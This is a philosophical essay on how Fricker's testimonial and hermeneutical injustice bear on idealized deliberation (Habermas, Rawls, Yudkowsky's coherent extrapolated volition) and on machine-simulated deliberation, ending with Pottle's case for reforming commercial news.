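# Testimonial and Hermeneutical Injustice in Idealized and Machine-Simulated Deliberation

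## Deliberation as a standard, and two ways of being wronged as a knower

Deliberation is discussion in which people give one another reasons before they settle a question together. Many political philosophers study it as a practice and also use it as a standard. They hold that a law or policy is legitimate if the people who must live under it could agree to it after reasoning together on fair terms. Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher and social theorist, gave the best-known version of this idea.

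A bare vote lets fifty-one people impose a rule on forty-nine without hearing from them or trying to justify it to them. In deliberation, the majority has to listen and give reasons, and the discussion also brings out facts and objections that no single participant had at the start. Both advantages depend on people being able to say what they know and on others taking it in.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker named two ways in which that can fail. Her general term is epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower. In testimonial injustice, a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about who the speaker is. In hermeneutical injustice ("hermeneutical" means "having to do with interpretation"), a person cannot make an important experience understood because their group had too little part in shaping shared concepts. The Internet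 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* credits her with the first explicit account of the subject, in 2007, though earlier writers, particularly black feminists, had described much of the phenomenon.

Fricker herself later connected these injustices to politics. In a passage quoted in course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, she argues that citizens who suffer an unjust deficit of credibility or intelligibility cannot get the fair hearing they need to contest a decision. A real meeting in which either happens therefore falls short of the deliberative standard. It is much less clear how to judge an idealized meeting that exists only in a philosopher's argument, or a machine's imitation of one.

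### Five kinds of deliberation

Suppose a town has to decide whether to close its only night shelter. Residents, including some who sleep at the shelter, meet in a school hall for two evenings, argue, and vote. This is *actual deliberation*, with its usual faults: people on night shifts miss it, tenants keep quiet in front of their landlord, and the most confident people talk longest.

*Idealized deliberation* is an imagined discussion in which nobody is coerced and everyone has equal standing and full information. People use it as a standard for judging real decisions. Someone who objects to the closure might ask whether the residents would still have voted for it if nobody had feared the landlord and everybody had seen the shelter's accounts. That vote never takes place, so any answer is a claim about what would have happened, and people can only argue for or against it.

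The other three kinds, AI-mediated deliberation, simulated deliberation and computed reflection, need a language model. This is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage will continue, then trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Persona prompting means instructing the model to answer as a person of a given identity or outlook, such as a retired bus driver who once slept rough. The answer comes from patterns the model picked up in training and from the instruction, without any such person taking part.

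In *AI-mediated deliberation*, real people give their views, and a model drafts, summarizes or moderates. The townspeople might each type a paragraph about the shelter and receive a draft statement that the model predicts most of them will accept. In *simulated deliberation*, models play the participants, and no person speaks. An official might set up fifty personas to match the town's census and read the transcript of their debate. *Computed reflection* is a machine's estimate of what people would conclude if they knew more and reasoned better. The official might ask a system what the residents would think of the closure after reading all the research on homelessness and thinking about it for a year.

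Computed reflection and idealized deliberation are closely related, since both concern a conclusion that nobody has actually reached. In practice they differ because a machine returns a definite answer, which an official can act on the same day.

### Testimonial injustice

Every hearer has to judge how far to trust a speaker, usually quickly and on little evidence. In *Testimonial Injustice*, the opening chapter of *Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker (2007) accepts that hearers use stereotypes to do this and sees nothing wrong with it in itself, since some stereotypes are reliable. A hearer owes a speaker credibility in proportion to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth. A speaker suffers a credibility deficit when their word is given less weight than it deserves.

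Identity prejudice is prejudice for or against people because of a feature of their social identity, such as race, gender or class. In Fricker's central case of testimonial injustice, identity prejudice in the hearer causes a credibility deficit for the speaker. Even a deficit too small to make the hearer disbelieve the speaker is an injustice. The prejudice also need not be a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Fricker's example of a feminist who sincerely believes in equality but still finds herself reacting badly to women who run for office.

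Her main illustration comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, a young black man, Tom Robinson, stands trial for raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer, Atticus Finch, shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm has been disabled since a machinery accident in his boyhood. This should clear Robinson, but the jury is all white, and there is almost nothing he can safely say to it. Mayella had in fact tried to kiss him. If he says so, the jurors will take him for a presumptuous liar, but leaving it out makes a guilty verdict even more likely. When the prosecutor asks why he ran from the house, Robinson answers that he was scared, and the prosecutor treats this as a sign of a guilty conscience. Asked why he did Mayella's chores for nothing, Robinson says that he felt sorry for her. This answer does the most damage, because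 in that courtroom a black man's pity for a white woman implies that he is better off than she is.

Fricker insists that the jurors sincerely find Robinson guilty, rather than convicting him while secretly thinking him innocent. Prejudice has distorted how they judge the evidence itself, which is why Finch's last plea is that they believe Robinson. Fricker (2017) keeps to this view in *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice*, arguing that testimonial injustice is by definition unintended, so someone who knows that a speaker is credible and sets out to make other people doubt it commits a different wrong.

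The prejudice that ruins Robinson in court would also have followed him into work, schooling and politics. Fricker calls testimonial injustice *systematic* when it comes from a prejudice that follows a person across different parts of life, and *incidental* when it does not. For example, the injustice is incidental when the referees of a science journal are prejudiced against a research method. They wrong the researchers who use it and may badly damage their careers, but the prejudice does not follow those researchers into other parts of their lives.

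For Fricker, a hearer who gives a speaker's word too little weight commits testimonial injustice only if something in the hearer's judgement is ethically bad, and she identifies that as prejudice. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a man she has met and finds him listed under medical sciences. When he criticizes a theory in her specialism, she discounts his opinion somewhat, as she would any doctor's. He is in fact an ethicist employed by a medical department. His word receives less weight than it deserves, but Fricker considers this an unlucky mistake and not a testimonial injustice. Even if the search had been careless, Fricker says, there would be no testimonial injustice, because carelessness makes the hearer a worse reasoner but does not insult the speaker as a knower.

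This boundary is less secure than the example makes it look. McGlynn, in *Epistemic Injustice*, a handbook chapter on the debate, reports a case from the philosopher Ishani Maitra. A police officer dismisses a rape victim's report merely because of her shifty manner. Suppose that such behaviour really is a fairly reliable sign of lying. The officer then relies on no prejudice, and on Fricker's account the woman has simply been unlucky. Maitra thinks that he wrongs her. McGlynn offers some replies on Fricker's behalf: the sign may be reliable in general and useless among rape victims, or the officer may just have failed at his job. The first reply seems right about this case, but it works by denying what the case asks us to suppose. If Maitra's verdict holds, a hearer with no prejudice at all can still do a speaker this kind of wrong, and an ideal that merely removes prejudice would leave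 some of it in place. (Kristie Dotson, another philosopher, builds her account of silencing on the hearer's ignorance and does not require prejudice.)

Fricker does not count a single case of credibility *excess* as testimonial injustice, since believing someone too readily hardly insults them as a knower. McGlynn cites Emmalon Davis against this view. Davis points to audiences that treat one member of a group as the spokesperson for all of it. They give the speaker more authority than any one person could have, but still treat her as interchangeable with the other members of her group. The same objection could apply to a persona that stands in for a whole group.

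### Hermeneutical injustice

Fricker (2006) set out the second wrong, hermeneutical injustice, in *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation*, a year before the book appeared. Her main case, that of Carmita Wood, comes from Susan Brownmiller's memoir of the American women's movement.

Wood worked at Cornell University in the early 1970s, first as a laboratory assistant and then as an administrator in nuclear physics, where a professor subjected her to persistent sexual advances. The stress grew until she left. When she applied for unemployment insurance, she had to explain why she had left but had no accepted way to describe the reason, and her claim failed. Later a group of women, including the two lawyers who took on her appeal, planned a public speak-out about such treatment but had no name for it to put on the advertisement. They wanted a term that covered a range of persistent behaviour,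 from the blatant to the barely noticeable. Someone, whom McGlynn identifies as Lin Farley, suggested "sexual harassment", and the others agreed at once.

The *hermeneutical gap* in this story is a concept missing from what Fricker calls the collective hermeneutical resource. In *Think Interview* (2023), a conversation with the philosopher Stephen Law, she describes this resource as the concepts and social meanings that anyone can use in the confidence that anyone else will understand. The resource therefore contains only what the vocabularies of many groups have in common, so a concept that one community uses every day can still be missing from it.

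*Hermeneutical marginalization* causes the gap. Some groups contribute less than others to the shared stock of concepts because of their social position. Fricker mentions journalism, politics, academia and the law as places where concepts come into general use, and women in 1970 held few of the influential posts in any of them. Bartlett (2022) explains in *Children and Marginalization* that the experiences of such a group never enter the collective resource, so people can think or talk about them only in a half-formed way. Marginalization also makes the gap unjust. A patient with a disease that medicine has not yet described lacks a concept she badly needs, but she has only had bad luck if nobody's exclusion explains the lack.

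The harm occurs on a particular occasion, when someone needs to make the experience intelligible, to herself or to somebody else, and cannot. For Wood, that occasion was the insurance claim. The professor also lacked the concept, but he did not need it, and its absence may well have suited him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Fricker's analogy of a welfare state that provides free health care but no dentistry. No citizen has dental coverage, but only those who cannot afford a dentist go without treatment. A person can therefore be marginalized for years, and live with a raised risk of the injustice, before an occasion arises when she suffers it.

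The failure varies widely in degree. In the extreme case described in the Fricker and Law interview, a person cannot fully understand her own experience. In the mildest, she understands it and can explain it to many people, but the employer or police officer in front of her lacks the concept. Philosophers disagree about where Wood belongs on this scale. McGlynn notes that several have challenged Fricker's reading of the case, and that women in Wood's position may have known a good deal about what was happening to them without having the concept.

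He also points out a difference between Wood and Wendy Sanford, another of Fricker's examples. Sanford had blamed herself for what turned out to be post-partum depression, until she heard of the condition at a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The concept she needed already existed, whereas in Wood's case, at least as Fricker tells it, someone had to invent the concept. A discussion that is good at spreading what some participants already know might therefore have helped Sanford but not Wood.

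Fricker's later work classes both testimonial and hermeneutical injustice as *discriminatory* epistemic injustice. After criticism from David Coady, Fricker also accepts a *distributive* kind, in which someone receives less than their fair share of an epistemic good such as education or expert advice.

### What each wrong depends on

On these definitions, the two discriminatory wrongs have different sources. Testimonial injustice has a perpetrator, a hearer whose prejudice distorts their judgement. This can fairly be called a vice if the word does not imply blame. One of Fricker's examples is a father in the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley* who dismisses a woman's well-founded suspicion of murder as "female intuition". He listens badly, but McGlynn reports that Fricker excuses him because sexist stereotypes were so common in his society that he could hardly have avoided them.

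On Fricker's account, hermeneutical injustice is purely structural and has no perpetrator. A hearer may try in earnest to understand a speaker and fail because they do not share the concepts they need. Fricker warns that people can suffer this injustice even when everyone makes reasonable efforts in good faith. She recommends patient listening, which helps a little, but thinks that only much greater social equality would stop new gaps in shared concepts from appearing.

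The division has exceptions. Elizabeth Anderson, a political philosopher, imagines a list of expert witnesses that officials have not updated for years, so courts keep calling the same white men. No hearer misjudges the people left off the list, because they never get to speak. Fricker accepts this as a structural form of testimonial injustice. Conversely, McGlynn asks about someone who deliberately kept a woman like Sanford from learning a concept that was already available. That looks very much like hermeneutical injustice with a culprit. The two wrongs also compound each other. A speaker who struggles for words because the concept is missing sounds less believable even to an unprejudiced hearer, and a prejudiced hearer believes her even less.

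Still, the division is good enough to state the problem. Idealizing a deliberation changes some facts about the participants and their situation while holding others fixed, and so does building a machine that imitates or replaces a deliberation. The problem is to determine which of these wrongs depends on a hearer's vice, which depends on the shared stock of concepts, and whether an idealization alters the vice or the stock.

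## The view that ideal conditions remove epistemic injustice

A jury that disbelieves a man because he is black is deliberating badly, so to imagine it deliberating well is to imagine it without the prejudice. Defenders of idealized deliberation can therefore call testimonial injustice a fault of real discussions, and add that people need the ideal to recognize it as a fault.

Defenders of this view find the most support in Habermas's theory of discourse. The political philosopher John Rawls and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky offer two other versions of the ideal, in which nobody has to convince a prejudiced audience because nobody gives testimony.

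### Habermas's rules of discourse

Habermas starts from sincere conversation. In *communicative action*, a speaker tries to reach an understanding with a hearer, whereas in *strategic action* a speaker tries to get their own way. Giladi and Petherbridge (2021) explain in *The Vulnerable Dynamics of Discourse* that a speaker seeking understanding claims at once that the statement is true, that they mean it, and that it is proper to say in the circumstances. The hearer can accept or contest each claim. When ordinary conversation breaks down over such a claim, the participants can turn to *discourse*, in which they test it openly by giving reasons. For Habermas, a norm is valid exactly when everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in a rational discourse.

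Habermas took his rules for such a discourse from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Hammond (2025), in *Deliberative Democracy Without Deliberation*, quotes them from a book of 1990. In substance they are:

- Everyone who is able to speak and act may take part.
- Anyone may question any assertion.
- Anyone may introduce any assertion.
- Anyone may express their attitudes, desires and needs.
- No coercion, internal or external, may stop a speaker from using these rights.

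Habermas's *ideal speech situation* is a discussion that meets these conditions. In the town deciding about its night shelter, the people on night shifts would be in the hall. A man who sleeps at the shelter could say he needs it, without having to present his need as an argument about the public interest. The rule about internal coercion covers the tenant who keeps quiet in front of a landlord who has never threatened him.

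### From the rules to the credibility deficit

These rules protect speaking, and testimonial injustice often happens to people who have already spoken. Tom Robinson took the stand and answered questions. There was a good deal that he could not safely say, which breaches the last rule, but lifting that threat would not by itself have made the jury believe him. The case for the ideal therefore needs the principle behind the rules, that only the better argument should decide what the participants accept. With that principle in place, it runs as follows:

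1. In an ideal discourse, nothing except the better argument moves the participants.
2. Identity prejudice lowers the weight of a speaker's word for reasons unconnected with the evidence, so it is an influence other than the better argument.
3. An ideal discourse therefore contains no credibility deficit that comes from prejudice.
4. A real discussion that contains such a deficit breaches the ideal, and the breach explains what is wrong with the discussion.
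5. Testimonial injustice is therefore a reason to keep the ideal.

The second step does not require prejudiced hearers to notice any outside influence, because an influence can be something other than an argument without anyone noticing it. On Fricker's reading, Robinson's jurors sincerely think that they are following the evidence. Their sincerity shows that participants cannot certify their own discussion as ideal by checking how it feels to them.

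Habermas comes closest to explaining such hidden failures with his account of systematically distorted communication, which, according to Giladi and Petherbridge, he describes as concealed strategic action. This account fits the jurors loosely at best, since they are trying to reach a true verdict. Giladi and Petherbridge also cite the philosopher Amy Allen, who complains that Habermas "screens power out of the lifeworld". The lifeworld is the shared background of culture, institutions and upbringing from which people speak. Allen thinks that racial and gender subordination persists in that background and reappears in what people say to one another. If she is right, rules for conversation can't prevent a prejudice that the participants already learned as children. This is a serious gap in Habermas's explanation of where credibility deficits come from, but it doesn't undermine the first three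 steps, because they concern only what an ideal discourse would contain.

There is a good argument for the last step. Someone who says that Robinson suffered a credibility deficit must have some idea of how much a hearer guided by the evidence would have believed him. Susen argues in *Between emancipation and domination* that a social theory committed to emancipation has to show on what grounds it criticizes domination, and he connects Habermas's answer with the ideal speech situation. A critic who rejects the ideal because real hearers are prejudiced may also lose her grounds for objecting to their prejudice.

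Still, the argument supports only part of the ideal. To say that the jury wronged Robinson, a critic needs a standard of fair belief, such as Fricker's rule that credibility should match the evidence, but need not suppose that everyone affected would eventually agree about anything. The conclusion also covers only credibility deficits caused by prejudice. Maitra's police officer, who relies on no prejudice, could claim to be following the better argument. Pottle objects that even a perfectly fair hearing does not supply a missing concept.

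### A presupposition of argument

No meeting has ever satisfied the rules completely, and some critics think that pretending otherwise does harm. Hammond quotes Lynn Sanders's complaint that in deliberative theory mutual respect "is assumed, not investigated". Iris Marion Young objected that the standard favours one style of argument over the ways less privileged people tend to speak. Chantal Mouffe went further, arguing that the ideal speech situation is impossible even in principle, so aiming at it conceals the power at work in every real discussion.

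Hammond replies that these critics misunderstand what kind of thing the ideal speech situation is. Many researchers and practitioners treat it as a design for meetings. They select citizens at random for an assembly, give them information and hire facilitators, and some have scored parliamentary debates against its rules. Habermas called this reading a "persistent misunderstanding". He also criticized Joshua Cohen, another theorist of deliberation, for wanting social institutions to mirror an ideal procedure as closely as possible. Habermas thought democratic procedures always operate in surroundings they cannot control.

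He claimed that people who argue seriously already presuppose the ideal. Suppose a tenant reads out the shelter's running costs in the school hall. She is acting as though the figures could change somebody's mind. If she were certain that the landlord's wishes would decide the matter, she would have no reason to read out the figures, except perhaps to put them on record. She may know that the landlord has too much influence, but she has to treat the discussion as one in which reasons can count. On Hammond's reading, the gap between this presupposition and what happens in the hall is useful because it gives citizens a promise they can hold their institutions to.

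The reply answers the objection that the ideal is unattainable, but it has a weakness. Hammond adds that citizens can keep the presupposition only until violations become serious enough to make them stop believing in the promise. People who are usually taken seriously can meet that condition far more easily. Robinson had good reason to think that no argument from him could count in that courtroom, and someone who has faced the same prejudice at school, at work and in politics may reasonably stop offering arguments at all. The people with the strongest complaint against a discussion may therefore be the least able to treat it as a place where reasons count.

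The reply also limits what anyone can infer from the ideal. Immanuel Kant's test of a moral rule asks whether a person could will that everyone follow it, which suggests that one person can carry out the test alone. Habermas (1998) argues instead that the test calls for a discourse in which everyone concerned takes part and each person has to adopt the perspective of everyone else. A philosopher, an official or a machine that privately works out what the townspeople would agree to does not meet this requirement.

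### Rawls's original position

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described a choice that one person can think through alone. In his *original position*, imaginary parties choose the basic principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance. They do not know their class, talents, place in society or conception of a good life, so none of them can tailor a principle to their own advantage. Since they have the same information and reason in the same way, Rawls says that a single party picked at random can represent them all.

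The parties in Rawls's original position do not testify to one another, so no one's testimony can be disbelieved. The veil of ignorance also hides each party's race and sex, so no party could discount another's word because of them. These conditions exclude testimonial injustice more thoroughly than Habermas's rules do, but they do so by removing the discussion in which it could occur.

The parties still need some knowledge in order to choose, so Rawls gives them the general facts about human society, including the principles of economics and the laws of psychology. People discover many such facts by listening to one another. In 1970, a theorist listing what was generally known about working life would probably have left out that sexual advances from superiors were driving women from their jobs. Many women could have told him so, in whatever words they had. If the people who compile general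 knowledge did not believe these women, or never asked them, the parties behind the veil would choose principles for workplaces without knowing that fact.

One possible solution is to give the parties all the true general facts, including those that nobody has yet accepted. But the person conducting the thought experiment would have to know which facts those are, and that person has a history of believing some people and not others. Rawls later restricted the parties to general beliefs that citizens publicly share, including uncontroversial scientific findings. This makes the exercise feasible, but lets past credibility deficits determine which beliefs are available. Either way, the injustice can occur before the choice begins, while people are still deciding what counts as known. In *Hearing as we see*, Chorny Elizalde likewise argues that the theories of Rawls and Habermas share fundamental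 problems for anyone who wants real dialogue among equals, and that epistemic injustice helps explain what they overlooked.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that an AI far more capable than any person should work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that. Philosophers had already developed full-information accounts, which identify a person's good with what that person would want if they knew enough. Yudkowsky extended the idea to everyone alive and intended a machine, rather than a philosopher, to compute the answer.

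His simplest example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. It is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. *Extrapolating* a volition means working out what someone would want after specified improvements. Yudkowsky lists several:

- **Knowing more.** Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
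- **Thinking faster.** Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find a simpler method after another week's thought.
- **Being more the people we wish we were.** Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, when in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With his hatred reduced, he would be horrified by his earlier decision, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.
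- **Having grown up farther together.** The machine also has to model how people would influence one another, because nobody develops alone in a padded cell.

The volition is *coherent* where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and few people's strongly conflict with them. This differs from a majority vote, since a strong and settled wish among 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60 per cent. Where the wishes diverge, the machine should leave the options open.

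This process could remove prejudice at several points. Knowing more would remove a prejudice that survives only because its holder has never seen good evidence against it. Fricker's feminist reacts badly to women running for office but already wishes she did not, and the Steve example suggests that the machine would discount her reaction. People who never get a hearing would count too. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, includes young children and uncontacted tribes, on the grounds that ignoring the wishes of powerless people mistreats them. Because the machine works from a detailed model of each mind, the man at the shelter would not have to persuade anybody in a school hall.

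The last condition, however, brings listeners back in. If the machine models people growing up together, the modelled people hear and judge one another, and some may discount others out of prejudice. Yudkowsky suggests that the process could ignore social influences that people would not want included. Whether they would want their own prejudices ignored depends on what they are like, and he does not assume the best of them. He considers a case in which only 20 per cent of people care about fairness and the other 80 per cent vote to disenfranchise them. Asked whether the design should rule this out, he answers that "predetermining the outcome makes it a farce". At most, he would let someone inspect the result and switch the machine off.

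Yudkowsky now thinks that nobody should attempt this soon. Arbital presents coherent extrapolated volition as the ideal aim for a superintelligence that its builders can align perfectly, but as far too difficult for a first attempt. In a note added to the page in 2023, he doubts that humans of ordinary intelligence should try it even with a long time to deliberate. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay last updated in May 2025, he calls the approach unworkable for a first advanced AI because what the machine would have to learn is too strange and complicated. These doubts are about whether anyone can build such a machine safely, and he has not withdrawn the claim that what people would want under better conditions is the right thing to aim at.

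### Stipulating and predicting

The claim that nobody would suffer a credibility deficit under ideal conditions can be a stipulation or a prediction. Someone who stipulates it is defining ideal conditions to exclude discussions with prejudiced hearers. Someone who predicts it is making a claim about what real people would conclude if the prejudice were removed. Arguments for the view often start with the stipulation and end with a conclusion that only a prediction could support.

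Suppose the residents meet again about the shelter, and each of them gives every speaker exactly the credibility they deserve. The man who sleeps there says that if it closes he will go back to a doorway by the canal, and everyone believes him. The residents might then vote to keep it open, because they understand what closing it would do to him. They might instead feel sorry for him but vote to close it, because the same money would pay for permanent rooms for six other people. Nobody commits testimonial injustice in either case, so we cannot predict the residents' vote just from knowing that they judge credibility correctly.

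If an ideal discussion is defined as free from prejudice, then every ideal discussion is free from prejudice, whatever its participants conclude. Predicting a particular conclusion requires further premises about the participants' evidence, values and reasoning. Requiring unanimity does not remove this need, because the definition does not determine what each participant could accept. Stipulating full information helps a little, because it rules out agreements that rest on false beliefs, but someone still has to find out which beliefs are false. The philosopher Charles Mills objected that ideal theory encourages people to neglect the injustices it assumes away, but even a theorist who neglected none of them would need these further premises.

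It is sometimes easy to predict what people would have decided without prejudice. Tom Robinson's jurors in *To Kill a Mockingbird* would very probably have acquitted him, since the evidence about his left arm should have been enough. Policy decisions seldom depend on a single fact, and predicting them also requires deciding how much about the people to change. Suppose that a juror starts to weigh black witnesses' words fairly on the morning of the trial. He still has all the beliefs about his town that he formed over decades of not listening to half its people. If those beliefs are removed too, he becomes a man with a different past, perhaps from a town that would never have prosecuted Robinson. These two versions of him could easily disagree about a new school or a tax, and an instruction to remove the prejudice could mean consulting either one.

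Yudkowsky acknowledges this problem. He wants the extrapolation to be a matter of fact and to approximate what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into a person's mind, had them think for a year, or let them grow up for another fifty. He uses *distance* to mean how hard it would be to explain the resulting wish to the person as they are now, and *spread* to mean how unpredictable the result is. When the distance is great, he would give the result more power to forbid things than to require them.

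Because he is making a prediction, he has to accept that the answer could be ugly, so he cannot promise that the 80 per cent will treat the 20 per cent fairly. A defender who replies that unfair people were not idealized enough is again defining idealization to include fairness instead of predicting its result. Arbital describes a compromise in which extrapolated versions of the project's contributors could reject humanity's answer. The machine would then rerun the extrapolation without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. This makes a decent outcome more likely, but to the extent that it does, the designers have chosen the outcome themselves.

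Stipulating ideal conditions is still useful for criticism. If the residents laughed at the man from the shelter and then voted to close it, a critic can say that the vote lacks the authority of a fair discussion. But she needs evidence about what those residents would have concluded in a fair discussion before she can say that they would have kept the shelter open.

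## The view that a fair hearing does not supply missing concepts

Residents who give the man from the shelter exactly the credibility he deserves still have to understand what he tells them using the concepts they brought into the hall. In *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation*, the political theorist Justin Pottle (2025) argues that those concepts can put the man at a disadvantage even when everyone follows the rules. Pottle wants to keep deliberation and agrees with its defenders that a speaker's influence should match the strength of their reasons, but he thinks these defenders pay too little attention to what happens before anyone speaks.

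### How a fair discussion can weaken a claim

Pottle's first premise is that people inherit most of the concepts they think with. They also inherit *frames*, which are ways of presenting an issue that make some features look important. Concepts and frames make some things easier to notice and some inferences easier to draw, but they are not beliefs, since people can use the same ones to form opposite opinions. Two residents might disagree about whether the shelter works while both assume that people become homeless through their own bad choices. Pottle mentions rags-to-riches entertainment as one source of the idea that poverty is a personal failure.

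According to his second premise, this inheritance changes when someone finds that the available concepts do not fit her experience and adjusts them or makes new ones. Before the change can spread, she has to explain the misfit to people whose experience the old concepts still fit. If everyone could take part equally, the vocabulary would still have gaps, but everyone would have had a fair chance to point them out. In fact, hermeneutical marginalization has denied some groups that chance, so the gaps are concentrated around their experiences.

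A discussion today uses the vocabulary that this history produced. Pottle cites sociological research on "resonance", which finds that claims are most likely to spread when they fit what people already assume. A speaker from a group that had little part in shaping the shared concepts may have to describe her experience in terms that suit it badly, to listeners who find her conclusion strange. This can happen even if nobody in the room is prejudiced or breaks a rule. Pottle concludes that a procedure can be fair now and still leave some speakers with less influence than their reasons deserve.

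He says that testimonial injustice arises during an exchange, between a speaker and a hearer, whereas hermeneutical injustice arises from earlier exclusions, between the speaker and the whole community whose concepts she has to use. If Tom Robinson's jurors had lost their prejudice on the morning of the trial, they could have believed him that afternoon. But no such change in attitude would have given the officials who handled Carmita Wood's insurance claim the concept of sexual harassment. Rules about how people treat one another in a discussion can therefore forbid testimonial injustice much more easily than they can prevent hermeneutical injustice.

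Pottle names three harms to speakers in this position:

- **Influence.** Listeners may lack the terms they need to understand some of the speakers' claims, let alone find them convincing.
- **Respect.** Nobody takes up the speakers' claims on their own terms. Pottle thinks that constantly describing oneself in a vocabulary that leaves out one's experience wears away self-respect, and he compares this to W. E. B. Du Bois's account of seeing oneself through the eyes of a contemptuous world.
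- **Consideration of interests.** The discussion starts from the way better-placed people understand the problem. If the residents begin with rough sleepers as a nuisance to shopkeepers, the man from the shelter could answer all their questions without anyone asking what he thinks the problem is.

These harms also weaken the usual case for deliberation, which depends on everyone being able to get their meaning across.

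### Retribution and the innocence argument

Pottle's main example is American criminal justice. He says mainstream debate usually takes place in terms of retribution, the idea that offenders should suffer because they deserve to. People in prison can hardly join that debate, so it mainly reflects the values, interests and emotions of people outside. A former prisoner who joins it may find listeners distrust him because of his record. Even if his audience trusts him completely, he still has to persuade people who regard prison as natural or unavoidable. He will probably do better by arguing that a sentence was too long for the crime than by questioning whether a crime calls for suffering at all.

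Arguments about the death penalty show how a campaign can succeed without challenging this assumption. Public support for executions has declined, and Pottle cites research by Baumgartner, De Boef and Boydstun that attributes the decline to "innocence frames". These present the death penalty as wrong because courts make mistakes and will execute innocent people. A firm believer in retribution can accept this argument and keep that belief, since an innocent person does not deserve punishment. According to Pottle, more citizens now oppose the death penalty for this practical reason, but their attitudes to its moral legitimacy have not changed much.

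The man from the shelter could win in the same way. He might show that he lost his home because his employer went bankrupt, and the residents might vote to keep the shelter open for people like him. But they would still assume that a homeless person has to earn help by being blameless.

The example shows how an argument can succeed by leaving an assumption unchallenged, but it is a weaker case of a *missing* concept. Most people know what rehabilitation means. A former prisoner who defends it has the word that Wood lacked, but his audience finds the idea less compelling than punishment. Pottle tends to group claims that are hard to understand with claims that are hard to accept. A hearing has failed if listeners cannot understand a claim, but listeners who understand it and reject it may simply disagree, so Pottle needs some further reason to call the speaker's disadvantage unfair.

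### Wilson's proposal to adjust the rules

James Lindley Wilson, a political philosopher, had already worried about disadvantages of this kind, which he calls *content-based inequalities*. Some claims carry more force than others because they fit the surrounding culture, regardless of who makes them or how good their supporting arguments are. In his book *Democratic Equality* (2019), Wilson holds that citizens owe one another's views "appropriate consideration". Bagg explains in *Review of Democratic Equality (James Lindley Wilson) for Political Theory* that this places a duty on listeners, so Wilson can accept the persuasive advantage that a speaker gains through talent and effort while objecting to one that comes from the listeners' bias.

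Wilson accepts that unjust systems of communication lie behind content-based inequalities, but he gives priority to correcting for these inequalities within the discussion, which he calls "deliberative triage". Participants would give greater priority to the judgements of disadvantaged speakers and limit how much they consider those of advantaged speakers. Other theorists would recruit extra members of disadvantaged groups, or let them speak earlier and for longer.

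Pottle thinks these measures are worth having but doubts that they can succeed on their own, because they compensate speakers for a flawed vocabulary without changing it. He borrows a distinction from Dotson. In a first-order change, people bring their behaviour into line with beliefs and values they already hold. Filling a gap in their concepts is a second-order change, and replacing a whole flawed framework is a third-order change. Pottle thinks deliberation is good at first-order change. An extra half-hour for the shelter's users might help the residents apply their standards consistently, but it could easily leave those standards unchanged.

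Listeners could also try to revise their concepts when a speaker challenges them, as Fricker recommends. But they have to assess the challenge using the very concepts the speaker is challenging, so they may accept it as a small correction and carry on much as before. Pottle reads the success of the innocence argument this way.

Bagg raises a different objection to Wilson, that nobody can observe consideration. A listener who sincerely weighs a view and rejects it may act exactly like one who never took it seriously. This is especially a problem for triage, because a facilitator can time speeches but cannot tell whether the residents have considered the landlord's opinion as much as triage allows. Wilson, however, relies on public measures as well as private virtue. He defends limits on campaign spending, for example, because they make it harder for citizens to neglect some views.

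### Pottle's case for reforming the news

Pottle looks for a remedy outside the meeting because he thinks shared concepts mostly come from outside meetings. Fricker likens adding to the common stock of concepts to offering someone a cup of tea, something one person does for another. Pottle doubts that countless small exchanges could explain how millions of strangers come to hold the same stereotype. He prefers an account he takes from the American philosopher John Dewey, in which news organizations, entertainers and politicians send the same ideas to many people at once. People then rework these ideas in conversation, and the institutions may pick up the results and circulate them again.

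He concentrates on commercial news. Advertisers want to reach people with money, and digital subscribers tend to be wealthy, white and strongly partisan, so publishers have reason to choose subjects and frames that appeal to these audiences. Publishers also gain by writing for the largest and most homogeneous group in their market. Low pay and insecure work make it harder to recruit and keep journalists from disadvantaged backgrounds. Even an editor with no prejudice would face these pressures. Pottle, in *Epistemic Injustice and the Electoral Connection*, argues similarly that politicians shape their messages to appeal to the groups of voters most useful to them.

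Pottle illustrates the effect of such pressures with Dixon's research on American local television news, which overrepresents African Americans in its crime coverage. Other things being equal, frequent viewers are more likely to hold false beliefs about how much crime their community has and what share of offenders belong to racial minorities. This is good evidence that news can distort beliefs, but weaker evidence that it leaves gaps an ideal discussion could not fill, because idealized deliberation already includes full information, which would correct a mistaken belief about crime figures. Full information would not settle whether criminals deserve to suffer, so the retribution example matters more to Pottle's case against the ideal.

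His own standard is *equal epistemic participation*, meaning that citizens should be able to influence shared concepts as equals. He uses it to find and correct faults in institutions as they appear, without first designing a perfect media system. For news, he suggests grants for nonprofit outlets, payroll tax credits for locally owned ones, programmes to recruit reporters from underrepresented backgrounds, and student-loan forgiveness for journalists. These policies would support journalism without letting the government decide which journalism is good. He is less keen on measures such as link taxes that strengthen publishers in the existing market, because publishers would still have reason to pursue better-off audiences.

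Pottle does not think that social media can replace large news organizations. Online communities such as Black Twitter have developed and spread new concepts, but someone has to bring those concepts to people outside the community. This is a reasonable argument for keeping large institutions, though it does not establish that nonprofit ones would do this better. Pottle argues mainly from incentives, but an outlet that depends on grants has funders to please, who may also be well off.

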